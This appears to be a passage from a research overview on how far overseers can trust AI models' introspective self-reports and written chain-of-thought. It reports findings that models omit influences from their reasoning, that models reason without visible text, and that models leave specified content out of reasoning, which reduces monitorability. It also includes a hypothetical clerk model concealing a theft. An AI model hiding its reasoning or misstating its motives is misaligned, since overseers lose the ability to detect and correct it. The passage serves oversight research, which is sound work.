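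Michel Desmurget and colleagues (2009) did something similar with patients who were awake during brain surgery, electrically stimulating their parietal cortex. The patients reported wanting to move a hand or speak, and with stronger stimulation they believed they had done so, although no muscle had moved. Overseers could run many more experiments of this kind on an emulation to learn which of its reports to trust.

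Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, doubt that such results show introspection, because a model may detect only that something is unusual. They added trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not change its activations. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an injected thought in these trials too. Even when the models could give a separate answer for manipulation by the prompt, they could not reliably distinguish it from an injected thought.

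Later experiments asked models where a change had occurred rather than whether one had occurred. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, altered the activations at one of ten positions in a prompt, or at none. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, altered one of nine sentences.

| Experiment | What the model had to report | Correct after a change | Correct with no change |
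|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey, Claude Opus 4.1 | Whether there was an injected concept, and which | About 20% | 100 of 100 |
| Zou and colleagues, three open models | Which of ten positions, or none | 44–66% on average (chance 10%) | 63–89% on average |
| Rubin and colleagues, OLMo 3 32B | Which of nine sentences | 89.6% (chance 11.1%) | Not tested |

The averages don't reflect how fragile this ability is. When Zou and colleagues labelled the positions with shuffled digits, their Llama model reported a change in 87% of the trials where nothing had been changed. They traced the reports to a few of the model's attention heads, the parts that copy information between tokens. One group influences whether the model reports a change, and one or two other heads influence which position it names. This is good evidence that the reports depend on the model's internal state, but such a narrow mechanism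 may not help a model describe its motives.

Rubin and colleagues found that an overseer could identify the altered sentence more accurately by using a linear probe on the same model than by asking it. The probe was correct 99.1% of the time. Early in training, it was already 98.3% accurate, while the model's answers were no better than chance. When the researchers made the change at a later layer of the finished model, the accuracy of its answers fell from 89.6% to 37.7%.

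Self-reports may work better for a model's learned habits. Singh and colleagues describe an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues (2025), who trained models to give randomly chosen weights to different features when classifying examples. The models reported these weights accurately, whereas the shoppers could not say what had influenced their choice. The models may have been recalling a stored fact about themselves without observing anything as they answered, but an overseer could still use the answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, reports mixed evidence that models have privileged access to their own states.

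### Reasoning written in human words

Language models also do some of their thinking in human language. Before answering a hard question, a reasoning model writes out a chain of thought, which an overseer can read without a decoder. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) explains that this text can be revealing because, as a model produces one token, information passes only from earlier layers to later ones. The model can send a result back to its early layers only by writing it down and reading it, so any sufficiently long chain of reasoning has to pass through the text. Brains have many loops that send signals back, so the clerk could work out a long plan without putting any of it into words.

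A model's written reasoning often leaves out what influenced its answer. In a common test, researchers slip a hint about the answer into the question. Chen and colleagues reported in 2025 that reasoning models mention relying on the hint less than 20% of the time, a result cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026). Like the shoppers, the models tend to give respectable reasons instead. Karvonen and colleagues found cases without planted hints in which the reasoning omitted important parts of a decision. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes evidence that models sometimes keep writing long after settling on an answer, but also that their reasoning tends to be faithful when they need it to do the task. A model might well need such reasoning to carry out a complicated theft, but perhaps not a simple one.

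Until recently, a model's written reasoning was still one of the best tools an overseer had. In December 2025 OpenAI judged most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not perfectly so", and found that reading their reasoning was far more effective than watching only their actions and answers. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their written reasoning, even when told that someone was monitoring it.

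The position had worsened by the end of the year. In September, Constantin (2026) reported in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that safety researchers thought OpenAI's Astra model did less of its reasoning in visible text. The UK's AI Security Institute tested this, and in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes without writing any working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they have difficulty sustaining this over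 tens of thousands of words.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) predicts that the trend will continue as models become more intelligent. Better pretraining and some architectural changes let models do more without writing out their reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, can also give them more control over what they write.

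Developers may be able to slow or reverse this. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe an extra training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning is informative about its own output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, and it helped in every case. It also helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models whose reasoning had not been degraded. However, reasoning can be a good guide to what a model will do without revealing its motive. For example, a clerk trained this way might write that it was about to send money to Malta without saying who owned the account.
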